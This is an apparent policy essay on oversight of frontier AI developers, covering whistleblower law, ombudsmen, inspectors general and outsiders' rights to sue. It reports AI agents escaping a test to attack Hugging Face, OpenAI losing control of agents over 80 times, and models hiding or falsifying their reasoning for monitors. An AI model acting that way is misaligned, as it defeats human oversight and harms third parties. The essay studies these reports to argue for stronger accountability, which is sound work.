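Sayidali and colleagues use the attack on Hugging Face to examine whistleblower law. They imagine that an OpenAI employee had realised in June 2026 that agents might escape from the test and had warned a government agency. They conclude that it is unclear whether existing American law would have protected the employee.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An intrusion into one company's systems would probably not qualify, so the employee would need to point to a breach of SB 53 itself, such as a false statement about OpenAI's safety framework. European law might help more, because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger can be a breach. But many of the Act's duties depend on a model being on the European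 market, so a report about a model used only inside the company is less certain to count as reporting a breach.

The federal bill handles this case best because an employee would not have to identify a broken law. A warning that a particular test had an unguarded route to the internet would be specific enough, but a warning that the company was building something it could not control might not be, even if it were true and much more important. Courts have applied the same standard to federal employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe first, but they have never applied it to AI models.

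### What employees told Axios

A warning of the vaguer kind reached the public in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that some of them were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Researchers had seen advanced models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

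Outsiders already knew that stronger models existed. In August, Anthropic disclosed one called "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company used it heavily and had no plans to release it. Outsiders could not learn from such a disclosure how worried the staff were, or that employees felt executives had lost touch with the risks. In September, an insider told Fortune (2026) that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

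These accounts are hard to weigh. Mills's sources were anonymous, and nobody outside the companies knows whether "many employees" means dozens or thousands. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither reply contradicts the main claim. An outside body would get much better evidence, without exposing anyone, by anonymously asking all technical staff the same questions every few months.

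The employees also took a legal risk. Neither SB 53's AI provisions nor the federal bill protects someone who goes to the press. There are good reasons to send secrets about dangerous models to an official first, but an official can fail to act on a warning. European law handles this better by protecting public disclosure in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

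### Shares, visas and a handful of employers

A company can discourage whistleblowers without threatening anyone, because employees whose savings are mostly in its shares lose money if their warning delays a release. Anthropic's move to the stock market in 2026 should eventually let its staff sell shares without the company's permission, which would weaken one kind of control over them. But it also gives them reason to worry that a warning would lower the public share price.

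Employees on work visas may have to leave the country before a retaliation case is decided. A foreign specialist on an H-1B visa who loses a job normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the United States. The federal bill would let an employee go to court only if the Labor Department had not reached a final decision within 180 days. By then, reinstatement might be useless to someone who had left the country. A right to stay and work until the case ended would prevent this.

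The difficulty of finding another job may be the greatest deterrent to whistleblowing. Many of the whistleblowers whom Dyck and colleagues studied had to change industries, and only a few companies build frontier models. The federal bill forbids an employer from blacklisting its own current or former workers, but its definition of an employer does not seem to cover a rival that refuses to hire them. Rewards would help because they could replace years of lost earnings.

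### Fewer people who could speak

A company that needs fewer people to build a model will have fewer potential witnesses. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden danger has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With n such people, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 92% for 50 people but only 23% for five. In practice, colleagues' decisions to report are not independent, because they share the same bosses and fears, so even a large team may stay silent.

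By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. Someone could therefore carry out a questionable project with much less human help, even if the engineers are still there and people still read the code. Hume worried that men acting in groups feel too little shame, but a group at least includes people who might object, and such a project would have fewer of them.

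A developer could train its AI agents to report wrongdoing, but it would decide what counted as wrongdoing and who received the reports, and it could retrain an agent that reported too much. The public would again be relying on the developer's word. Complete logs that outside reviewers can sample would be a better substitute for employees who are no longer there to witness wrongdoing. Developers should also keep several people from different teams informed about every major training run and internal deployment.

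### The six questions

| Question | An employee suing under the False Claims Act | An employee reporting a danger at a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and can dismiss the watcher? | The company, though the law forbids retaliation | The company, with protection that depends on the employee's job and the kind of danger |
| Who pays? | The company, and later possibly a share of the money recovered | The company, often partly in shares. None of the AI measures offers a reward |
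| What can the watcher see without permission? | Whatever the job involves | The same, unless the company restricts knowledge of a model to a small team |
| Who can start an inquiry? | The employee, by filing a suit | The employee can report, but an official decides whether to investigate |
| What must follow a finding? | The Justice Department must investigate, and a court can order repayment | SB 53 makes large developers give anonymous internal reporters monthly updates. It does not require the attorney general to act |
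| Who checks the watcher? | The Justice Department and the court | Whoever investigates the report, if anyone does |

An employee who files a False Claims Act case can force the government to look at the evidence, but an employee with a safety concern can only report it to an official, who may not act on it. Many governments have offices whose main job is to take up such complaints, and some of these offices can demand documents and publish what they find.

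## Ombudsmen and inspectors general

An ombudsman investigates complaints from the public about a government body or a firm. An inspector general works inside a government agency and reports on it to the agency's head and the legislature. Both can usually demand documents and publish their findings, but neither can usually order anyone to act on them.

### From Swedish prosecutor to British adviser

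A Swedish king created the first version of the ombudsman's office in 1713 to watch his officials while he was abroad. Parliament took it over during the decades of weak royal power that followed, as Axberger recounts in *Back to the Roots*. The constitution of 1809 made the ombudsman a permanent agent of parliament, which elected the first, Lars Augustin Mannerheim, in 1810.

Sweden's parliament still elects its ombudsmen, and there are now four. The constitutional article reproduced in the Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *Chapter 13, Article 6* lets them read the records of any court or public authority and requires officials to give them the information they request. They can also start legal proceedings, and public prosecutors must help them if asked. They now spend more effort on preventing mistakes than on prosecuting them, according to the office's own history, *The Office was established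 in 1809*. The power to prosecute may still make officials take the ombudsmen's advice more seriously, though that would be hard to measure.

Finland copied the office of ombudsman in 1919 and Denmark in 1955, according to nordics.info. The Danish version, which relied on criticism and recommendations, became the usual model abroad. Britain's parliamentary ombudsman, created in 1967, can compel witnesses and documents much as a High Court judge can, but can only recommend a remedy.

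Public bodies usually comply with ombudsmen's recommendations. The ombudsman for local government in England has reported for years that councils carry out about 99% of its recommendations. The European Ombudsman, who investigates the European Union's institutions, has reported satisfactory responses to around 80% of its proposals. These are the ombudsmen's own figures, and in them a £300 payment for a delayed care assessment counts the same as a major reform. A government that paid 1,000 awards of £500 each and refused one worth £10.5 billion would have followed 99.9% of the recommendations but paid less than 0.01% of the money. An ombudsman can also raise its compliance rate by recommending only what a body is likely to accept.

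### The women's state pension age

The British government has refused a recommendation of about that size. A 1995 Act scheduled a rise in women's state pension age from 60 to match men's, and many women born in the 1950s said they learned of it too late to change their plans. The parliamentary ombudsman found that the Department for Work and Pensions should have begun writing to them 28 months earlier, and called the delay maladministration, the legal term for a failure in how officials do their work.

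In March 2024 the ombudsman recommended paying each woman affected between £1,000 and £2,950. The department had already indicated it would refuse, so the ombudsman took the unusual step of asking Parliament to intervene. About 3.6 million women were affected, and the government put the cost at up to £10.5 billion, according to Sky News' *WASPI women compensation bid rejected again after government review* (2026).

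In December 2024 ministers accepted that there had been maladministration and apologised, but refused to pay any compensation. The campaign group Women Against State Pension Inequality (WASPI) went to court. During the case it emerged that Liz Kendall, the minister who made the decision, had not seen relevant evidence from 2007. WASPI says this was one of the department's own surveys, according to Financial Reporter's *Government rejects WASPI compensation bid for second time*. Kendall's successor, Pat McFadden, agreed to decide again.

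McFadden told the House of Commons on 29 January 2026 that the government had completed its new decision (Parallel Parliament's *Women’s State Pension Age Communication* (2026)). It again refused compensation. He accepted that letters could have gone out earlier, but argued that most of the women would not have read an unsolicited letter about pensions, and that those who knew least were the least likely to read one (MoneyWeek's *Waspi women compensation rejected again by the government*). WASPI disputes both points. Ministers also concluded that compensation would be neither fair nor feasible (Pensions Age's *Government rejects WASPI compensation again after revisiting original decision*).

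The ombudsman had already investigated whether the delay harmed anyone, so a minister who reopens that question is judging the government's own case. There is still a respectable argument for letting ministers refuse, because voters can remove a government that spends £10.5 billion badly but cannot remove an ombudsman. A frontier developer could not use this argument, because the public does not elect its executives.

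The ombudsman's investigation produced an admission and an apology, but only a lawsuit made the government reconsider. Even when such a lawsuit succeeds, it usually requires ministers only to decide properly, and they can follow the proper process and still refuse.

### Two watchdogs that companies fund

An ombudsman can be strong even when industry funds it. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between financial firms and their customers. Firms pay for it through a compulsory levy and case fees, and cannot switch to a more lenient ombudsman. If the customer accepts a decision, it binds the firm and a court can enforce it. The service received more than 300,000 complaints in the year to March 2025, many of them about car finance. It typically finds for the customer in about a third of cases.

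The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service hears disputes from consumers and small businesses, generally after the firm has had a chance to respond. Its awards are capped, and it can't order a bank to change a risky business model. Although it is independent of the firms, the government can still restrict its powers. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed limiting its freedom to find against firms that had followed the regulator's rules.

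Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta chose the board's first co-chairs and helped them choose the other early members. It put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. Meta cannot take back money already given, but the board will eventually need more. Meta must follow rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It only has to respond to wider policy recommendations, within 60 days. By the board's count in 2025, Meta had carried out or made progress on about three-quarters of these recommendations.

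The board's reach is narrow. In 2022 it received nearly 1.3 million appeals and published 12 decisions. Users cannot appeal to it about how Meta's software ranks posts, which may matter more than any single removal. The board also relies on Meta for information. When it reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts in 2021, it asked Meta 46 questions, and Meta declined to answer seven. Later that year the board complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. The public learned the scale of that programme from documents that an employee, Frances Haugen, had copied.

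The Financial Ombudsman Service is a better model for AI than Meta's Oversight Board because Parliament created it and firms cannot opt out. The Oversight Board does have one feature worth copying, a deadline for Meta to respond publicly.

### Inspectors general and their two audiences

The US Congress passed the Inspector General Act in 1978 for 12 federal bodies, and by July 2026 there were 70 inspectors general set up by law. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) quotes the Senate committee's reason for the Act. Auditors had been working under the officials whose programmes they audited, which the committee called an inherent conflict of interest. Auditors in Gujarat had a similar conflict because they were hired by the factories they audited.

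An inspector general has direct access to the agency's records, can subpoena documents from outsiders, and hires staff independently. Employees can complain to the inspector general, who must protect their identities. The agency's head cannot block an audit or investigation, except sometimes for national security reasons.

Inspectors general report to both their agency's head and Congress, which makes their findings hard to suppress. Every six months, most send a report to the agency's head, who has 30 days to pass it to Congress and may add comments but not change it. They report "particularly serious or flagrant problems" to the head immediately, and the head must forward the report unaltered to Congress within seven days, a procedure known as the seven-day letter. Boeing's representatives had no similar channel when their managers explained away their concerns about MCAS.

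In fiscal 2024 inspectors general issued 2,042 audit, inspection and evaluation reports, and their investigations led to 3,675 criminal prosecutions and 1,015 civil actions, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning research group. They have also sharply criticized American regulators, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission over the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

The benefits of this work are harder to judge. Estimates of money saved often include potential savings, which exist only if the agency acts on the advice. Critics quoted by the Congressional Research Service say that inspectors general focus too much on whether programmes follow the rules and too little on whether they work. Exceptions include a 2018 audit which concluded that the Job Corps, a federal training scheme, could not show that it helped people into jobs related to their training.

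### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general. They received a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and their agencies cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. The Congressional Research Service counts 18 removals early in the term, most press reports give 17, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities counts 15 in the first week.

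The law required the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive reason for each removal. Trump gave neither, and told reporters that it was "a very standard thing to do". Ronald Reagan set a partial precedent in 1981 when he removed the inspectors general he had inherited, but he later rehired some, and the 30-day rule did not exist then.

Congress had tightened the rule only in 2022. Soon afterwards the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Congress’s Anti-Removal Power in Action* presented it as proof that Congress could make removals harder without forbidding them. However, this depended on Congress being willing to make them harder. Grassley and a Democratic senator, Dick Durbin, wrote to Trump to object, but the inspectors general stayed dismissed. Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* puts much of the blame for their loss of independence on Congress.

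Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" Trump had broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them (Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025)). She reasoned that the law entitled them only to another 30 days in office, and that Trump could then give proper notice and dismiss them again. She left open whether they might be owed something else, such as back pay, and the case was continuing in July 2026. In Becker's terms, detection was immediate, but the courts had imposed no penalty.

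### What the courts have left

The Supreme Court then ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026, that Congress could not require the president to have a good reason for removing members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The six-to-three decision overruled a precedent from 1935. Dozens of agencies run by boards or commissions have similar protections, which now look vulnerable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the same day, the Court upheld protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of that institution's "distinct historical tradition".

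*Slaughter* did not settle what happens to lower-ranking officials. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) describes a district court ruling that upheld protections for inferior officers, who work under a superior appointed by the president. In another case, Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor whom the Justice Department dismissed by email in July 2025, alleges that it fired her because her father is James Comey, a former FBI director and opponent of Trump. The law allows the removal of such prosecutors only for cause, after notice and a chance to reply (Furman, 2026, *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*). Judge Furman rejected the government's claim that the Constitution let it ignore these limits (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*).

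Higher courts may disagree with both rulings. If the rulings stand, a president could find it easier to remove an inspector general than a career auditor in the same office. If a new federal AI commission wrote rules and took companies to court, its members probably could not be protected from dismissal either.

### Fewer reports from smaller offices

The inspectors general's offices stayed open after the dismissals but produced fewer reports. *Oversight diminished* (2026), by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that has campaigned against the cuts, compared their output in the six months to March 2026 with the average for 2020 to 2024. Offices in Cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audit reports and 25% fewer investigative reports. By May 2026 their staff was on average 19% smaller than in December 2024. The three offices with the deepest staff cuts, at the Treasury, Education,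 and Housing and Urban Development, issued between 54% and 59% fewer investigative reports.

These numbers cannot separate the effects of the dismissals, the staff cuts, and a long government shutdown in the same six months. A review of one building also counts the same as a review of a whole department. But cutting a watchdog's staff is itself a way to weaken it, and doesn't require anyone to dispute its findings.

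Some replacements may be less willing to criticise. Eleven current and former staff said that new inspectors general had boosted the president and his appointees in ways that contravened their independence, according to NOTUS's *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'*. Political control is incomplete, however. Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability* reports that Joseph Cuffari, the Homeland Security inspector general, who kept his job in January 2025, told Congress in March 2026 that the department's "intransigence" was impeding a criminal investigation.

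Funding was another weakness for inspectors general. A council of inspectors general sets standards, investigates misconduct by its members and runs the website that publishes most of their reports. In September 2025 the White House budget office withheld the council's funds, which shut the council for more than a month. The website went offline, along with several pages where the public could report fraud.

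The evidence therefore suggests that a government can disable a watchdog without answering its findings, though in this case it only partly succeeded, and most of the audits continued. The offices had their own staff and, in the larger agencies, their own budget lines, and by law a deputy takes over automatically unless the president chooses someone else. A highly respected ombudsman with six assistants would have been much easier to silence.

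### The six questions

| Question | Britain's parliamentary ombudsman | US inspectors general |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and can dismiss the watcher? | The Crown appoints, with Parliament's approval. Both Houses can ask for a dismissal | The president, with the Senate's consent, or the agency's head. Whoever appoints can usually dismiss, after notice to Congress |
| Who pays? | Taxpayers | Taxpayers. The larger offices have their own budget lines |
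| What can the watcher see without permission? | Documents and witnesses, under legal compulsion, but not Cabinet papers | The agency's records, with some exceptions for national security |
| Who can start an inquiry? | Members of the public, who have had to go through an MP to complain about a department | The inspector general. Congress and employees can ask for one |
| What must follow a finding? | Nothing, though the ombudsman can report a refusal to Parliament | The agency must respond, and serious problems must reach Congress within seven days |
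| Who checks the watcher? | Parliament and the courts | Other inspectors general, through peer review and a misconduct committee |

### An ombudsman for frontier AI

Existing proposals are only outlines. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggested that the government explore an AI ombudsman for people harmed by AI systems. In a 2024 open letter, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The ombudsman would mainly help people who already know that something has gone wrong. The employees wanted a way to report dangers before they harmed anyone, which is the more urgent need at a frontier developer.

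The ombudsman should accept complaints from current and former employees, contractors, embedded evaluators, customers, and outsiders affected by a model, such as Hugging Face. Complainants should not have to show that a law has been broken. The ombudsman also needs the power to start an inquiry without a complaint, because staff may be too frightened to make one. To avoid the huge volume of appeals that the Oversight Board receives, the office should hear only claims of serious danger or of false statements about safety, and send disputes over refunds or rude chatbot replies elsewhere. It should publish how many complaints it turns away and why.

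The ombudsman's staff would need to search a developer's systems themselves. The records open to them should include:

- a list of all models, including those the company uses only internally
- complete test results and logs, including tests that the company abandoned
- incident reports, and the unredacted versions of audits and risk reports
- any requests for access that the company refused to outside evaluators.

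The ombudsman also needs the power to order a company to preserve evidence, such as the model that OpenAI deactivated after the Hugging Face attack. Storing a copy under tight security would have cost little.

A compulsory reply could combine Meta's deadline with the seven-day letter. For an ordinary finding, the developer's board would have 30 days to accept each recommendation or give reasons and evidence for refusing it. The ombudsman would hear the company's objections, decide on any redactions, and publish the reply. A finding of serious and immediate danger would go to the board and the regulator on the same day, and the board would have seven days to answer.

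A developer could release a model before the seven days are up, so the law could bar it from releasing the model, or widening its internal use, until the board had replied. The board could still reply within an hour and go ahead, so this wouldn't be a veto, but named directors would have to put their reasons in writing before anyone knew how the release would turn out. If the board refused, the regulator should have a fixed time to act or explain publicly why it would not.

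The office would need protection from companies and governments. The legislature should appoint the ombudsman for a single long term, so that nobody can offer reappointment as a reward. A levy on developers, set several years ahead, could pay for staff. The office should release its reports to the legislature and the public at the same time, and keep at least one copy on a website that the government's budget office cannot shut down.

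In the United States, an ombudsman's lack of power to give orders could help keep the office independent of the president. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Slaughter* applies to agencies that make rules, decide cases or sue on the government's behalf. Congress could place an ombudsman with none of those powers in the legislative branch alongside GAO, whose head the president cannot dismiss. Just Security's *Should Inspectors General Be Moved to the Legislative Branch* raises the same possibility for inspectors general. Developers would probably challenge the office's right to demand their records, and Congress might have to issue subpoenas itself.

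A developer could refuse a recommendation to delay, even from a well-protected ombudsman. If the developer did not reply, or knowingly gave a false reply, somebody would have to take it to court, and the court would first consider whether that person had standing to sue.

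## Rights for outsiders to challenge a developer

Auditors, employees and ombudsmen mostly report to an official, so a regulator that doesn't want to act can ignore their findings. Some laws reduce this risk by letting outsiders demand an answer or go to court themselves. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out a theory of such rights in *Tripartism* (1991). Under tripartism, a public interest group sees everything the regulator sees, takes part in the regulator's negotiations with the firm, and can sue the firm on the same terms as the regulator.

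### Why cooperation and capture grow together

A regulator and a firm both gain when the firm admits and fixes problems and the regulator overlooks trivial breaches. But either could gain more in the short run by exploiting the other. The firm could cheat while the regulator is lenient, or the regulator could punish breaches the firm admitted in good faith.

Ayres and Braithwaite analysed this as a repeated game. Let T be the payoff from exploiting a cooperative partner, R from mutual cooperation, P from mutual hostility, and S from cooperating with someone who cheats, with T > R > P > S. Let δ be the weight each side gives to the next encounter, which combines how much it values the future with the chance that they will meet again. If each side copies the other's last move, cooperation can last when

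δ > (T − R)/(T − P) and δ > (T − R)/(R − S).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation lasts only if δ exceeds two-thirds. Suppose both sides value the next visit at 95% of today's and have a 90% chance of meeting again. Then δ is about 0.86 and cooperation lasts. If rotation cuts the chance of meeting again to 50%, δ falls to about 0.48 and cooperation breaks down.

Limiting inspectors' discretion, another defence against capture, has a similar drawback, because inspectors can then no longer overlook a trivial breach in return for a firm's candour. A close relationship between inspectors and firms makes both cooperation and capture possible, and these defences weaken both. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore proposed leaving this relationship as it is and adding a third party to watch it.

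They also concluded that some capture is desirable. Suppose the inspector in the example gives 10% weight to the firm's payoff and 90% to the agency's. The inspector's gain from punishing a cooperative firm falls from 2 to 1.5, so the firm has less to fear from being open. The inspector still prefers to punish a firm that cheats, but would rather let it off once the weight on the firm's payoff passes 20%. A group that can read the files and sue makes it harder for the inspector to become that friendly with the firm.

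The group might be captured too, or pursue aims that few people share. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critical reply to Ayres and Braithwaite, argues that they underestimated how subtly interest groups exert influence, and that their proposals would probably not make regulation serve the public better. Ayres and Braithwaite's answer was to keep the group's position open to competition, so a rival could replace a group that had grown too comfortable.

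Ayres and Braithwaite called their argument purely theoretical, but one of them had seen how the possibility of scrutiny can work even when a group is short of staff. In the early 1980s, Australia's federation of consumer organisations could sit on only about 50 committees that wrote product standards. The standards body still warned it about other committees that might affect consumers, because the federation would probably find out later and cause trouble. This is one favourable example, and the record of laws that give outsiders similar powers is a better test.

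### Suing polluters under the Clean Water Act

The US Clean Water Act of 1972 lets people sue a polluter for breaching its permit if the polluter harms their interests. They must first give the polluter and the government 60 days' notice, and they generally cannot sue if the government is already prosecuting the case diligently. Penalties go to the Treasury, but a court can make the polluter pay a successful plaintiff's legal costs. Most plaintiffs are environmental groups, from national organisations such as the Natural Resources Defense Council to associations that look after a single river.

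These groups have a great advantage in court because permit holders must measure their own discharges and file public reports. A group can often prove a breach by comparing a company's figures with its permit. Many cases settle, so the share that groups win at trial is a poor measure of their success.

A dispute over a waste incinerator in South Carolina shows why the right to sue matters. In April 1992 Friends of the Earth and another group notified the owner, Laidlaw, that they intended to sue. Laidlaw asked the state to sue it first, and Laidlaw's lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee. The state settled for $100,000 on the last day before the notice period expired. A federal judge decided that the state had not prosecuted the case diligently, so the groups could go ahead with their suit.

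The judge found that Laidlaw had exceeded its mercury limit 489 times between 1987 and 1995, and fined it $405,800. He estimated that Laidlaw had gained about $1.1 million by not complying. By Becker's condition, the fine alone would not deter even a company that was certain of being caught. The judge, however, expected the legal costs to add to the deterrent.

The Supreme Court has repeatedly restricted who can bring such cases. In *Gwaltney* (1987), it ruled that citizens cannot sue under the Act over violations that have completely stopped. In *Lujan* (1992), an endangered species case, it required a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, and held that a vague plan to visit the animals' habitat some day was not enough. But in Laidlaw's case in 2000, the Court found a sufficient injury because local people had stopped using the river out of reasonable concern about pollution.

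*TransUnion* (2021) tightened the rules again. A credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list that included terrorists. The Court let 1,853 of them claim damages because the agency had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because the false alerts had stayed in the agency's files.

Like those unsent credit reports, an unreleased AI model that might escape poses a real danger but has not yet harmed anyone in particular. A federal court might well reject a lawsuit from a worried member of the public, even if Congress had authorised it. People can ask a court to prevent a future harm only if they can show that it is imminent, and by then the court may be too slow to help.

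### British super-complaints

Under Britain's Enterprise Act 2002, consumer groups that the government has designated, such as Citizens Advice and Which?, can make a "super-complaint" that some feature of a market is significantly harming consumers. They do not need an injured plaintiff to do so. The competition regulator must publish a reply within 90 days, with its reasons and any action it plans.

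Citizens Advice used the procedure in September 2005 to complain about payment protection insurance, which was supposed to cover loan repayments if a borrower fell ill or lost a job. Many customers did not need it or could never have claimed. The regulator replied on time and opened a study, and a second regulator then investigated. A ban on selling the insurance at the same time as the loan was delayed, partly by a bank's legal challenge, and took effect in 2012. Financial firms eventually paid customers about £38 billion, mostly because of separate action by financial regulators, the ombudsman and the courts.

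The complaint therefore got a prompt hearing because of the deadline, but the remedy took more than six years. A regulator can also reply on time but refuse to act. In 2009 the beer drinkers' group CAMRA complained about the agreements that tie many pubs to particular suppliers, and the regulator decided to take no action. CAMRA challenged the decision, and the regulator consulted again but reached the same conclusion.

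A 90-day deadline would be too long when an AI model is about to be released, but it would suit complaints that a developer keeps breaking its published commitments. Filing a complaint also costs a group little compared with a lawsuit. The main weakness is that the government designates the groups that can complain, so a minister could leave out one that caused trouble.

### noyb and the Irish regulator

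The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, allows non-profit groups to complain on behalf of individuals. On 25 May 2018, the day it took effect, the Austrian group noyb filed four complaints accusing Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp of forcing users to accept the use of their data. France's regulator handled the complaint against Google and fined the company €50 million within eight months.

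The other complaints went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because the companies had their European headquarters there. In a 2021 draft decision, the Commission accepted Facebook's main legal argument, that personalised advertising was part of its contract with users. It proposed fining Facebook €28 million to €36 million for failing to explain this clearly. Regulators in other countries objected, and the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit, overruled the Irish regulator in December 2022. The final fines were €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram, more than four and a half years after noyb complained.

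The Irish regulator had to supervise many large companies and make decisions that would survive an appeal. Ireland also gains jobs and tax revenue from these companies, which may have influenced its regulator, but the delay does not prove regulatory capture. Whatever the reason, noyb's legal right achieved little at first because the regulator could take as long as it liked. The case progressed when other regulators, which had no such companies to please, could force a vote. The EU has since adopted time limits for these cross-border cases, which apply from 2027.

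### Complaints and alerts under the EU AI Act

The EU has avoided one part of this problem for frontier AI by making the European Commission, through its AI Office, responsible for enforcement instead of the country where a developer is based. Article 89 of the AI Act lets downstream providers, which build their own products on a developer's model, complain that the developer has broken the rules. Article 90 lets a scientific panel of independent experts send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it should be subject to the stricter rules for the most capable models.

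The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and, if necessary, restrict it or order its withdrawal. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Articles 89 and 90 set no deadline for a decision, and neither obliges the Commission to investigate.

The companies that have the right to complain also have a reason to stay silent. A start-up that depends on a developer's model may worry that complaining would lead to lost access or worse terms. Being attacked by OpenAI's agents would not by itself have given Hugging Face the right to complain. Campaign groups and members of the public can send information to the AI Office, but Article 89 does not give them the right to make a formal complaint.

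The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. No Article 89 complaint or Article 90 alert appears to have become public by early December. The scientific panel was still getting established and held its second regular meeting, the first in person, on 23 November (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). The Commission did not need an alert to question developers. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

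Uuk also describes a weaker form of the participation that tripartism gives outsiders. The Act's Advisory Forum brings together companies and civil society groups, and in November it elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial ones. The AI Office updated members on its enforcement work. The Forum gives outsiders some information and a chance to comment, but it is only advisory and gives them no right to sue.

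Outsiders will also struggle to complain about incidents they never hear of. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident, but that its reporting duty may not cover future incidents.

### The Midas Project's allegations in California

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a small non-profit campaign group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, the California law that requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. OpenAI had classified its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said that under OpenAI's own framework, this classification should have triggered safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

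OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The framework's meaning was genuinely in dispute, but OpenAI had both written it and been the first to interpret it.

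The second allegation, in September, is easier to check. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a framework that OpenAI published in May. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and to give each a tier from one to three. The Midas Project found no such tiers in OpenAI's safety reports for GPT-5.6 Preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had published assessments under a different framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

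An outsider can detect missing tiers, like a polluter's missing discharge report, by comparing the promise with the document, without understanding how the model works. OpenAI could have assigned the tiers privately, but the public would then have to take its word for them. A group with such evidence might be able to sue under the Clean Water Act, but SB 53 lets only the attorney general seek penalties and does not require a reply to the group.

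California has since sued OpenAI, apparently for reasons other than the Midas Project's complaints. The attorney general served a subpoena on 29 September as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The lawsuit, filed on 16 November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and did not follow its own internal policies, which is close to the Midas Project's charge. But the investigation began with an attack that was already public, so there is no good evidence that the complaints prompted the case.

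The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the company told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but would not give detailed information about all the incidents and answered subpoenas largely with public material and a few dozen redacted communications. Johnson (2026) asked OpenAI for comment for *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* but reported no response. No court has yet tested these allegations. If they are true, even a state with subpoena power had trouble getting the facts, and a campaign group would have much less chance of getting them.

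### Do AI developers dominate the public?

Several writers have argued that it is unjust for outsiders to lack these rights even if developers behave well because, as Pettit holds, people under a kind master are still dominated. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this argument to AI companies, whose algorithms can influence what people think and do, while those people have no comparable power over the companies. It borrows three remedies from Pettit: protecting the weaker party, regulating the stronger one, and giving the weaker party new resources. A right to sue is an example of the third.

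Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, rated six oversight arrangements on whether affected people can effectively contest decisions. Frontier developers' voluntary commitments got the lowest rating, "failing", because developers can revise them alone and nobody affected can challenge a decision to release a model. Rost calls this domination "in Pettit's precise sense". The EU AI Act did slightly better, but Rost still rated it "strained", partly because civil society groups cannot get the documents they need to check high-risk systems.

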